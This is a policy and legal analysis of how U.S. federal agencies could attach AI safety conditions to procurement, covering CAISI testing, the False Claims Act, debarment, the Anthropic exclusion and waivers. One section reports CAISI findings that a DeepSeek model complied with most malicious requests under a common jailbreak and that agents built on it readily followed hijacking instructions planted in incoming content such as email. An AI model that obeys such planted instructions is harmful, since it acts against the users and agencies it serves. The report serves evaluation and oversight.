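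The best use of CAISI is to publish test results for each open-weight model, because CAISI can test public weights without the publisher's permission. Covering every version would be difficult, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model and the result may behave very differently from the one CAISI tested. CAISI could publish a short set of tests for agencies to repeat on altered versions, and keep its own staff for the original models.

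Any of these options would protect agencies but do little for everyone else, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals can use them whether or not any agency does. Federal buyers could influence the decision to publish only if the developer also wanted government contracts. OpenAI and Google, for example, sell closed models to agencies and also publish open-weight ones. A condition covering every frontier model they train would apply to the open-weight models before release, but it would raise all the legal problems of placing conditions on a company.

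Supporters of open models argue that avoiding them would not make agencies safer. Will reported that more than 230 companies signed a letter in July warning that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't detect, and arguing that open models help customers avoid depending on one supplier. Both points are fair reasons to let agencies use open models, but they don't weaken the case for testing those models first.

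### Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has shown that it can test a model without its developer's help. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, one of which, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

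The second result matters more for an agency, because an AI agent that reads incoming email could encounter instructions planted by an attacker, while the agency's staff are not trying to get the model to write malware. The first result is less informative about criminals, who can remove a downloaded model's refusals anyway.

The evaluation is the kind of public, model-by-model evidence agencies need, but they can't count on more of it if officials did tell CAISI in June to stop reporting publicly. Small contractors choosing a model for a federal product might then have no way to see the results of later evaluations.

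Congress could exclude Chinese models without waiting for test results. The China FIREWALL Act of 2026 (H.R. 10670) would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it on 18 September and introduced it on 1 October with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican. The House Oversight and Government Reform Committee has the bill.

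The bill would cover civilian agencies, unlike the Pentagon's existing ban on Chinese AI. Because it would also cover devices, it would apply to a model that an employee downloaded for free, which an ordinary purchasing condition would not cover.

The part about software would be harder to apply. An American company might take a Chinese open-weight model, retrain it on its own data and sell it under a new name. A drafter has to decide whether the result still counts as Chinese-developed, and how a supplier several contracts away would find out. The small firm with the document tool would again depend on the developer behind its API to tell it. An agency could ask for a signed statement of which base model a product uses, but the statement's accuracy would depend on the information suppliers passed along.

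Banning models by origin is also a crude substitute for testing their safety. Agencies may have good reasons to distrust a Chinese company's model, including the risk of deliberate tampering that a test would miss. But a ban would not address an American open-weight model that was just as easy to hijack. Requiring a published CAISI result for every open-weight model agencies run, regardless of origin, would cover that case too.

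## Penalties: false certification, responsibility findings and debarment

A supplier that accepts a safety condition can still break it or lie about meeting it. If the government ends the contract, the supplier loses only future sales. Under the False Claims Act, it can owe several times what the government has already paid, and officials can also deny it new contracts through a responsibility finding, a suspension or a debarment.

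### How the False Claims Act applies to two safety statements

The Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. The government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, must prove that there was a claim, that it was false, that the company knew this, and that the falsehood was material to payment. Suppose a developer signs two statements to win a contract for a summarising tool:

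- The access statement: "We gave CAISI access to this model at least 30 days before release."
- The framework statement: "We follow our published safety framework for every frontier model we train."

The claim is the easiest element of a False Claims Act case to prove, because every invoice is a claim. Courts can treat all the invoices under a contract as false if the company lied to win the contract, an approach the Supreme Court accepted in 1943 in a case about electrical contractors who had rigged their bids. A developer that lied to get a free trial would probably face no liability under the Act, because a free trial produces no invoices.

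A company can also be liable for what it leaves out. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a mental health clinic that billed Medicaid for specific kinds of therapy without disclosing that many of its staff lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be false if the omission makes it misleading. An invoice for "AI services, October" gives so little detail about the model that an omission would hardly make it misleading, so an agency should get the safety statement in writing.

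The phrase "causes someone else" matters when an agency buys a developer's AI through a reseller. If the developer gives the reseller a false access statement and the reseller passes it on in good faith, the developer may be liable even though it has no contract with the government. Tillipman expects the fear of liability to push main contractors to demand AI safety terms from their suppliers. But Baker Botts predicts that whistleblowers will sue "the company holding the contract", not the one that controls the technology, and even a reseller that did nothing wrong would have to pay lawyers to show it.

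#### Falsity

Whether the access statement is true depends on two dates and a version number. CAISI's records and the developer's release log would usually be enough to check it, provided the contract defined "access" and "release".

The framework statement covers hundreds of decisions, many of them matters of judgment. A plaintiff would have to show that the developer departed from the version in force, and vague terms such as "severe" risk would give the developer room to defend its decisions. Courts disagree about when a professional judgment can be false. In *United States v. AseraCare*, a 2019 hospice case, the Eleventh Circuit held that a doctor's opinion that a patient is terminally ill is not false merely because another doctor disagrees. The Third Circuit took a broader view of falsity in 2020.

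Some framework promises are easier to check. If a developer promises to run a named biological test before every release and has no record of running it, the plaintiff doesn't need an expert on risk.

#### Knowledge

A company "knows" a claim is false if it actually knows, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the truth. The plaintiff does not have to show that the company intended to defraud anyone.

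*United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) concerned pharmacies accused of overstating their "usual and customary" prices to government health programs. The pharmacies argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the test is what the company itself believed when it submitted the claim.

A developer's release team would know when the company gave CAISI access, so a false access statement would be hard to explain as anything but a lie or serious carelessness. An honest mix-up over version numbers might be a defense. For the framework statement, *SuperValu* could help either side. A developer can't rely on vague wording if its safety staff had told managers that the company was breaking the framework. If the managers sincerely believed the company was complying, it is probably safe even if they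 were wrong. The hardest cases would be those where the executive who signed never asked the safety team.

#### Materiality

A false statement is material if it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding". It helps the plaintiff if the government regularly refuses to pay over the same violation, but if the government paid in full despite knowing about the violation, that is strong evidence for the defense.

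If CAISI access was a condition of eligibility, the agency can say that it would have rejected the offer without that access. A plaintiff suing over the framework statement would have to convince a court that the agency would have stopped paying for a good summarising tool because its developer skipped a safeguard on a different model. The plaintiff could succeed, but the argument would be weaker if the agency had kept using the tool after reading about the lapse in a newspaper.

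### What calling a clause "material" adds

Baker Botts thinks OMB labeled the neutrality requirements "material" to set up fraud claims. The Energy Department also used the label. A contractor warned by the same label on a safety clause would find it harder to claim later that it thought the requirement was a formality. The label would also be evidence that the agency cared about the requirement when it signed the contract, and it might help a whistleblower's suit survive an early motion to dismiss.

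But the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* that the government's label is relevant, though not decisive. Otherwise the government could make companies certify compliance with every federal law and sue over any violation, however trivial. In *United States ex rel. Folliard v. Comstor* (2018), cited by Baker Botts, a federal court found that a breach of trade rules was not material because agencies had kept buying from the seller despite knowing about it.

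An agency that wants the label to count in court should therefore act on it, for example by withholding payment the first time a developer breaks the clause and recording why. If the agency keeps paying invoices after it learns of a breach, later defendants can use those payments to argue that the clause was not material.

### What a lie about testing could cost

Liability is three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025 the Justice Department set that penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 per claim. If an agency paid $250,000 a month for a year, or $3 million in total, and the access statement was false from the start, the penalties for the 12 invoices would total $171,696 to $343,428. Damages would depend on how a court values a model that worked but had never been through testing.

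| Court's view of the untested model | Loss | Loss tripled | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing to the agency | $3,000,000 | $9,000,000 | $9.17–9.34 million |
| Worth 10% less than the agency paid | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1.07–1.24 million |
| Worth the full price | $0 | $0 | $0.17–0.34 million |

The government would argue that it would never have bought the model had it known the truth, and should recover everything it paid. The developer would reply that agency staff used the model happily all year. If the court agreed with the developer, the lie would cost it little more than a month's revenue from the contract. An agency could reduce this uncertainty by stating in the contract how much less it would pay for an untested model.

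Damages grow with the size of the contract. If a developer had received the full $200 million available under one of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, triple damages on the whole sum would be $600 million, far more than any single fine under the state safety laws. Damages on a dollar-a-year deal would be trivial, regardless of what the model could do. A company that reports its own violation within 30 days and cooperates can have the multiplier cut to two.

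### Settlements over cybersecurity

No court appears to have decided a false claims case about frontier AI safety. The closest examples are the Justice Department's cases against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity.

| Company | Settlement | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, March 2025 | It reported a security score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. |
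| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | Raytheon used an internal system without required security controls for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. |
| Illumina | $9.8 million, July 2025 | It sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities while claiming that the software met security standards. |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | A laboratory working on defense contracts lacked antivirus software, and the university submitted a misleading security score. |

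The $13 million settlement of November 2026 was larger than any in the table. The settlements show that the Justice Department will pursue a security failure without proof that anyone exploited it. In the Illumina case, the department alleged that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. A developer that lied about CAISI access could therefore face a case even if its model had done no harm.

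MORSECORP's score resembles the access statement, because investigators could compare one reported number with another. Illumina's case is closer to the framework statement, because the government also questioned whether the company's security program was adequate. Illumina settled, so no court ruled on that allegation.

### Challenges to whistleblower suits

Whistleblowers started the cases against MORSECORP, Raytheon and Illumina. Whistleblowers can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers, and they filed 1,297 new suits in fiscal 2025, according to Baker Botts. They would matter even more for AI safety, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer followed its framework, but an engineer on the safety team might know that it didn't.

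In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held these suits unconstitutional for the first time, in a case brought by a doctor, Clarissa Zafirov. The judge reasoned that whistleblowers exercise enough government power to be federal officers, whom the government must appoint as the Constitution requires. The Eleventh Circuit reversed the decision on 1 September 2026. It held that whistleblowers are not officers because their role ends with the case and pays nothing unless they win, according to National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026).

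The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back for the Florida judge to consider whether whistleblower suits take executive power away from the President, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, and several Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question. If whistleblowers eventually lost, the Justice Department could still sue, but it would have much less inside information.

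A more immediate limit is that the government can have a whistleblower's suit dismissed over the whistleblower's objection. The Fifth Circuit's November opinion in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026) upheld the dismissal of a suit about Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trials. The government had argued that the suit lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden it with litigation. An administration that disliked safety testing could similarly dismiss a suit over a false access statement as contrary to its AI policy. Whistleblowers therefore can't keep enforcing a safety condition if the administration is determined to stop them.

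### Responsibility findings

A false claims case usually takes years. A contracting officer can act much sooner by finding a bidder nonresponsible, which disqualifies it from that contract. The seven responsibility standards include integrity and operational controls, so an officer could cite a developer's proven lie to CAISI or, with more difficulty, its failure to control its agents.

Officers seldom reject bidders this way. To approve a company, an officer only has to sign the contract, while a rejection requires a written explanation that the company may challenge. The government also collects little relevant information. Large contractors must report recent convictions and some civil and administrative penalties, but only those connected with a federal contract or grant. A developer that paid California a fine for breaking its own safety framework would generally not have to report it.

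An officer's finding applies to only one purchase. If officials keep rejecting the same company for the same reason without formal proceedings, courts may treat this as an unlawful debarment. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the D.C. Circuit ruled for a military supplier that lost successive contracts because of an audit report it had not seen. The court held that the company should have had notice of the allegations about its integrity and a chance to answer them. If a dozen agencies rejected OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, each copying the previous agency's reasoning, they would face the same legal risk.

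A published eligibility condition avoids most of this risk. If an agency considers only models that CAISI has had access to, it makes no finding about the company's character, and the developer can qualify for the next purchase by giving CAISI access.

### Suspension and debarment

An agency must suspend or debar a company to exclude it from new contracts across the government. A designated official in the agency makes the decision, not the contracting officer.

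| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the government during an investigation or legal case | Protect the government after officials have established the facts |
| Evidence | Adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need to act | A conviction, a civil judgment, or proof that misconduct more likely than not occurred |
| Chance to respond | After the suspension begins | Before the final decision |
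| Usual length | Up to 12 months, with a possible six-month extension, unless legal proceedings begin | Up to three years |

The listed causes for debarment include fraud, bribery, false statements and serious breaches of government contracts. Officials may also debar a company for any other cause serious enough to affect its "present responsibility". Existing contracts normally continue, but agencies cannot extend them. An agency head can approve a new award for a compelling reason.

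Under the FAR, officials may use these measures only to protect the government, not to punish. They must therefore ask whether the company is trustworthy now, not just whether it behaved badly before. A developer that lied about testing could avoid debarment by dismissing the managers responsible and hiring an outside monitor. Officials often put such steps in an administrative agreement, which lets the company keep competing for contracts as long as it complies.

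That flexibility frustrates people who want wrongdoers punished, but it could help AI safety. To avoid exclusion, a developer might agree to outside audits of its whole safety program, which an agency would struggle to require in an ordinary contract.

### A safety lapse outside any federal contract

Because the last cause is so broad, it can cover misconduct that did not involve a federal contract. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP in November 2012, citing its conduct in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers on an oil rig and did not happen under a government purchase. The suspension ended in March 2014, when BP signed a five-year agreement with terms on ethics, corporate governance and process safety, including an independent auditor. But BP had agreed to plead guilty to crimes including manslaughter before the suspension, so the agency did not have to prove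 that BP's safety practices were poor.

To win a conviction over OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had the necessary intent. OpenAI also investigated the breach, published a report and paused some training, which an official looking at present responsibility might count in its favor. If OpenAI had discovered the attack and concealed it, or lied to investigators, the case for suspension would be much stronger.

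Breaking a voluntary safety framework would be an even weaker basis. If a developer skips a promised test and nobody is harmed, officials would have to explain why that makes the developer an unreliable supplier of something else. A theft of weights caused by poor security would be easier to connect to the agency's interests, especially if the developer stored government data on the same systems.

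The main precedent for systematically considering companies' violations outside federal contracts is the 2016 rule that critics called the "blacklisting" rule. It carried out President Obama's 2014 executive order on fair pay and safe workplaces. Bidders for contracts above $500,000 would have had to disclose violations of 14 federal labor laws and equivalent state laws from the previous three years. Contracting officers, with help from new labor compliance advisers, would then have considered those violations when deciding whether a bidder was responsible.

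On 24 October 2016, the day before the rule was due to take effect, a federal judge in Texas blocked most of it nationwide. She found that Congress had already specified how the government should enforce the labor laws, so the President could not add a penalty of his own. She also objected that requiring companies to publicise violations they were still contesting raised free speech and due process problems. Congress cancelled the rule in March 2017 under the Congressional Review Act, which also stops agencies from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form without a new law.

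An equivalent rule for AI safety would avoid one of these objections, because no federal statute already prescribes penalties for breaking a safety framework. It would still fail on the others if it treated accusations as facts. Requiring developers to disclose only final judgments and admitted violations would fix much of this. But the state framework laws are so new that courts may take years to issue any final judgments, and until then contracting officers would have almost nothing to consider.

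### Anthropic's exclusion outside these procedures

In 2026 the government acted against Anthropic under two supply-chain statutes rather than through a responsibility finding, suspension or debarment. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The government formally designated Anthropic under both statutes on 3 March.

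Anthropic sued in California over the orders and one designation, and in Washington over the other. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, mostly favored Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin held that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. In her view, being barred from competing for government work is a standard example of a loss that entitles a company to due process. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his powers.

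In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The case concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security that applies to "any person". The majority found that training restrictions into Claude could count as "manipulating" a product, even without bad intentions. The definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

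Unlike Judge Lin, who saw retaliation, the D.C. Circuit majority saw a contract dispute. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could let Anthropic respond afterwards, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked.

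The Washington ruling leaves the Pentagon's exclusion in force, including for contractors that use Claude in their defense work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, given its record of reversing similar rulings.

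Under the majority's reading, one agency might require a developer to train its models to refuse dangerous requests while the Pentagon treats some of those refusals as a supply-chain risk. A safety clause should therefore specify which safeguards the government requires, so that a developer can point to the clause if another official objects. The clause would help in a dispute but might not bind the Pentagon.

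A future administration could also use the same reading against careless developers. If intentions don't matter, an agency might argue that a company with badly protected weights creates a risk that someone else will tamper with its model. No court has considered that argument. An agency using section 4713 must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and requiring the developer to fix its security would often be an obvious alternative.

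### Whether the government would exclude one of five suppliers

The Anthropic case shows that officials are willing to exclude a frontier developer. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and it excluded Anthropic for refusing to remove safety limits. Nobody has shown that it would exclude a supplier for being too lax about safety.

Even then, officials kept trying to buy Anthropic's models. According to Judge Lin's order, an under secretary emailed the company the day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By late August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. The Pentagon also gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

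Other cases suggest that officials make exceptions for suppliers they need. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing space businesses because Boeing employees had obtained a rival's confidential documents. The suspension lasted about 20 months, but the Air Force let Boeing compete for some launches in that time. Boeing had only one serious competitor, so the Air Force had fewer alternatives than a buyer of AI models has today.

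With five developers in CAISI's program, losing one is manageable if their models are roughly interchangeable. Most agencies could summarise case files with any of them. Losing a developer is harder if it has the best model for defending networks, since officials would be most reluctant to give up a model whose capabilities also make it dangerous. Exclusion also disrupts contractors that have built products on the developer's models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors relying on Anthropic face legal risk and disruption until the company wins.

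Agencies are more likely to use a narrower penalty. They could refuse to buy a new model until its developer gives CAISI access, and keep using older models that CAISI has already tested. The developer would lose sales of its most profitable product but could win them back within weeks, and the agencies would not have to replace their systems.

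## Waivers, exceptions and dilution

Penalties for breaking a safety condition don't matter if officials exempt the purchase or drop the condition. Suppose agencies adopted this one: "The agency will consider only models to which the developer gave CAISI access before release." Officials could weaken it in four ways:

- They could grant a waiver, which lets one purchase or a group of purchases go ahead although the developer gave no access.
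- They could write in a standing exception for a category such as pilot projects, so that nobody has to ask for a waiver.
- They could soften the text before adopting it, for example by changing "gave CAISI access" to "offered CAISI access".
- They could repeal the condition for everyone.

Softening is the hardest to track because outsiders need to know what the earlier text said. The White House cut the maximum testing period in the June 2026 order from 90 days to 30, GSA loosened most of its AI clause over three versions, and the Pentagon reduced its cybersecurity certification from five levels to three. Outsiders know about these changes because the earlier versions became public. The government has probably weakened other conditions in drafts that nobody outside it saw.

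### A narrow waiver for Huawei equipment

Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act bars agencies from buying certain Chinese telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. Part B also bars them from contracting with companies that use such equipment "in any part of their business", according to Blank Rome's *DoD Section 889 Telecommunications Prohibition Waiver Expires*. A contractor with Hikvision cameras in a warehouse that did no government work could therefore lose its federal contracts. Part B is thus a condition on the company, much like a requirement that a developer follow a safety framework for every model it trains.

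Congress allowed two kinds of waiver from Section 889. Agency heads could grant them for only two years, as Mayer Brown's *Expired DoD's Waiver on Section 889 Part B Prohibition* explains. A company seeking one had to justify the delay and submit a plan for removing the equipment, which the agency then had to send to Congress. The Director of National Intelligence could also grant waivers, without the two-year limit, if they served national security.

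When Part B took effect in August 2020, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition asked the Director of National Intelligence for a waiver to keep buying supplies, food, clothing, transport and care, according to Lange and Petrov (2020). The Director, John Ratcliffe, granted it until 30 September, but only for low-risk or high-volume services such as food and medical care, according to PilieroMazza's *DOD Receives Section 889 Waiver from Director of National Intelligence* (2020). The day before it expired, he extended it to 30 September 2022. Only the expiry date changed, according to PilieroMazza's *DOD Extends Section 889 Waiver to September 30, 2022* (2020).

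The Pentagon told Inside Defense that it was not seeking waivers for other kinds of purchase, but suppliers wanted broader relief. The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA 2020) welcomed the extension but complained that it left most of its members facing "a very problematic interim rule". The secrecy was also a weakness. According to Naylor Network, the Director declassified the extension only after signing it, and no public guidance explained what "low risk" meant.

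The waiver ended on schedule, and defense contractors had to comply from 1 October 2022. By then the Pentagon could no longer grant a new one itself. Among these rules, this is the best example of a waiver that stayed narrow and then ended, though accounts from law firms and trade associations can cover only the waivers that became public.

### Buy American waivers

The Buy American Act of 1933 generally requires agencies to buy goods made in the United States. According to GAO, agencies can buy foreign goods if domestic ones are unavailable in sufficient quantity or unreasonably expensive, or if a waiver is in the public interest. In 2021 President Biden set up the Made in America Office in OMB to review proposed waivers and post the justifications online (Inside Government Contracts, *The Made in America Office Website Is Live*, 2021).

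By June 2023, 17 agencies had reported 745 waivers on the public website, for items such as laboratory equipment, freight containers and weapons parts, according to GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2023). The total covers several domestic preference laws and may include duplicates. It leaves out purchases that agencies justified by the unreasonable cost of American goods, because agencies could not report them there. OMB told GAO in September 2025 that it planned no further action on that gap, on correcting errors or on publishing audit results. An earlier GAO review found wrong waiver or exception data in 6 of the 38 contracts it examined.

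The list makes waivers visible, but GAO's findings don't show that publishing the reasons for them reduced how many were granted. Allowing waivers for unavailability could also be a problem in AI contracts. An agency could nearly always argue that no other model matches the best one, so the waiver would be easiest to justify for the most capable model on the market.

Competitors can sometimes challenge a waiver. Mondaq's *Float Like a Butterfly Valve, Sting Like a BAA Requirement* reports that GAO upheld Unico Mechanical's protest against a Buy American waiver granted by the Army Corps of Engineers, and calls the decision rare. A developer that had given CAISI access would have a similar reason to object if an agency waived the condition for a rival.

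### Waivers in the defense cybersecurity certification

The Pentagon designed its CMMC waivers more tightly. Under guidance from January 2025, only the officials running a purchase can request one, and a senior acquisition executive must approve it, according to Crowell & Moring's *An Un[waiver]ing Commitment to CMMC*. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that the department's component chief information officer also reviews the request. Officials can waive the requirement for a whole class of purchases, but only with a planned expiry date. Because bidders cannot request waivers, they have one less opportunity to lobby.

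The waiver excuses the contractor from the assessment but not from the security measures. Drafters could do the same for model weights by letting an agency postpone an inspection while the developer's security duties continue. This would not work for CAISI access, because the duty there is to undergo testing, so postponing the test would suspend the duty itself.

These rules did not protect the certification from the July 2026 suspension, which made waivers from outside assessments unnecessary. Strict waiver rules may even encourage such suspensions, since changing the requirement for everyone can be easier than signing hundreds of exemptions.

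### Extensions and relabelling for high-impact AI

OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI bind agencies, not suppliers, but they show how officials respond when a safeguard would force them to stop using an AI system they want.

By 16 December 2024, two weeks after the Biden-era deadline, agencies had identified 227 uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety, and 206 of them (91%) had received extensions of up to a year, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. OMB considered each agency's reasons, its plans for reducing the risk in the meantime, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

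Agencies with extensions had still done some of the work. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. It also says that OMB granted extensions "in select cases", which does not fit a rate of nine in ten. Before the extensions ran out, the Trump administration replaced the rules and set a new deadline of 3 April 2026.

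Under the current memorandum, M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must renew it every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires a public summary of each waiver. If an agency keeps the AI use secret, it must still publish how many practices it waived.

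Agencies have barely used the waiver process. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April deadline, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described one waiver in use, for the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so it apparently didn't need the waiver.

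The low number is poor evidence of compliance. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about risk measures. Missing information doesn't prove that the safeguards were missing, and some agencies filled the gaps later. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026), and added the required details for its 90 deployed uses around the deadline. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Five departments, including Commerce, had not posted updated inventories.

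Other agencies avoided the practices by reclassifying AI tools as not high-impact. M-25-21 counts AI as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision, while the Biden rules also covered AI that significantly influenced one. Around the deadline, the Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. Some of these changes may be right, since an office assistant like Copilot is rarely the principal basis for a decision.

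Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 were labeled high-impact in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies had decided were not high-impact, although they fell into categories OMB presumes to be high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that the wording could serve as a loophole.

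The memorandum also makes standing exceptions to the practices for intelligence agencies and for small, short pilots that the chief AI officer has certified. An agency could avoid a CAISI condition in a similar way, without asking for a waiver, by calling its purchase a pilot or deciding that the model was not a "frontier" model.

### A cheap requirement that OMB withdrew

OMB repealed its government-wide mandate on secure software. Starting in September 2022, OMB memo M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers that they followed NIST's guidance on secure development. If a producer could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). OMB and CISA released a standard form for the statement in March 2024.

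The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into the FAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the mandate in a four-paragraph memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* quotes OMB director Russell Vought, who called the old policy "unproven and burdensome" and said that it had put compliance ahead of real security.

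Agencies may still use the form or ask for a list of a product's components, but each must now decide whether to do so. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for software companies as a result. If OMB withdrew a CAISI mandate, agencies could likewise keep the condition in individual contracts, and developers might face a different version from each agency.

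The software security attestation suggests that a condition may not survive even if it places little burden on suppliers. Steve Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writes that his industry group, SAFECode, "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome", and that its main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. He was thinking of companies with mature security programs, and small firms might disagree, but frontier developers are much more like the companies he had in mind.

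Vought's objection would apply more strongly to a requirement to publish a safety framework than to CAISI's tests. Publishing a framework mostly produces documents, which a hostile administration could easily describe as paperwork. The tests give the government information about a model that it would not otherwise have.

### What the cases predict for AI conditions

| Rule | Source | What happened |
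|---|---|---|
| Section 889, Part B | Congress wrote the ban itself | Director of National Intelligence waived it for low-risk defense purchases until September 2022 |
| Buy American | Congress wrote the preference and the grounds for exceptions | Agencies reported hundreds of waivers; the preference remains |
| CMMC | Congress ordered a framework, and the Pentagon wrote the requirements | Pentagon suspended outside assessments |
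| Software attestation | OMB memoranda under an executive order | OMB withdrew the mandate |
| High-impact AI practices | OMB memoranda | OMB extended most deadlines, and the next administration narrowed the scope |

A condition based only on an OMB memorandum will probably not survive a change of administration intact. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because the two memorandum-based rules in the table and the Biden purchasing terms for AI did not. A statute that only requires a department to write a framework, such as Section 1513 on AI security, is safer, but the department can still suspend the framework.

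Congress protected section 889's ban on Chinese equipment much better by writing it into law, but one case is weak evidence that a statutory testing condition would hold up as well. Suspicion of Chinese equipment was bipartisan, and American suppliers stood to gain from the ban. No comparable group of companies would gain from keeping a testing requirement, except perhaps the developers that already complied.

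The comparison is also imperfect because telecom equipment had substitutes. A contractor could replace a Huawei router with another brand and stay eligible. An agency that wants the best model for finding software flaws may have only one or two candidates, so officials would be under more pressure to grant a waiver. They would also want waivers for riskier purchases. Ratcliffe's waiver covered low-risk goods and services, while the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous are also the main reason an agency would want to keep it. This argument is based on incentives, and the best support for it so far is that officials kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos while excluding the company.

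A condition that requires only access to a model should produce few waiver requests, since it matches current practice. A condition that requires a model to pass safety tests would produce many more, because agencies would request a waiver whenever a model they wanted failed. In either case, low compliance costs should reduce waiver requests more reliably than they prevent repeal.

### Which safeguards have worked

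Expiry dates have the best record, but only when the official who wants the waiver cannot extend it. The Pentagon's section 889 waiver lapsed partly because only another official could renew it. By contrast, OMB controlled both the AI practices and their deadline, so a new administration could choose a later date.

The same case supports requiring a signature from someone outside the buying agency. Ratcliffe approved a narrow category, and the Pentagon didn't ask for others. A chief AI officer is less able to refuse, because M-25-21 also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Having one waiver in use could be explained equally well by relabelling or by the officer's personal signature discouraging requests.

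Requiring agencies to publish their reasons has exposed problems but has not clearly prevented them. GAO could count Buy American waivers, and Brookings could identify downgraded AI uses, only because agencies had to publish records. Publication rules should cover exceptions as well as waivers. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish summaries of decisions that an AI use in a presumed high-impact category is not high-impact, but OMB's 2025 reporting guidance sets a procedure and deadline only for publishing waivers.

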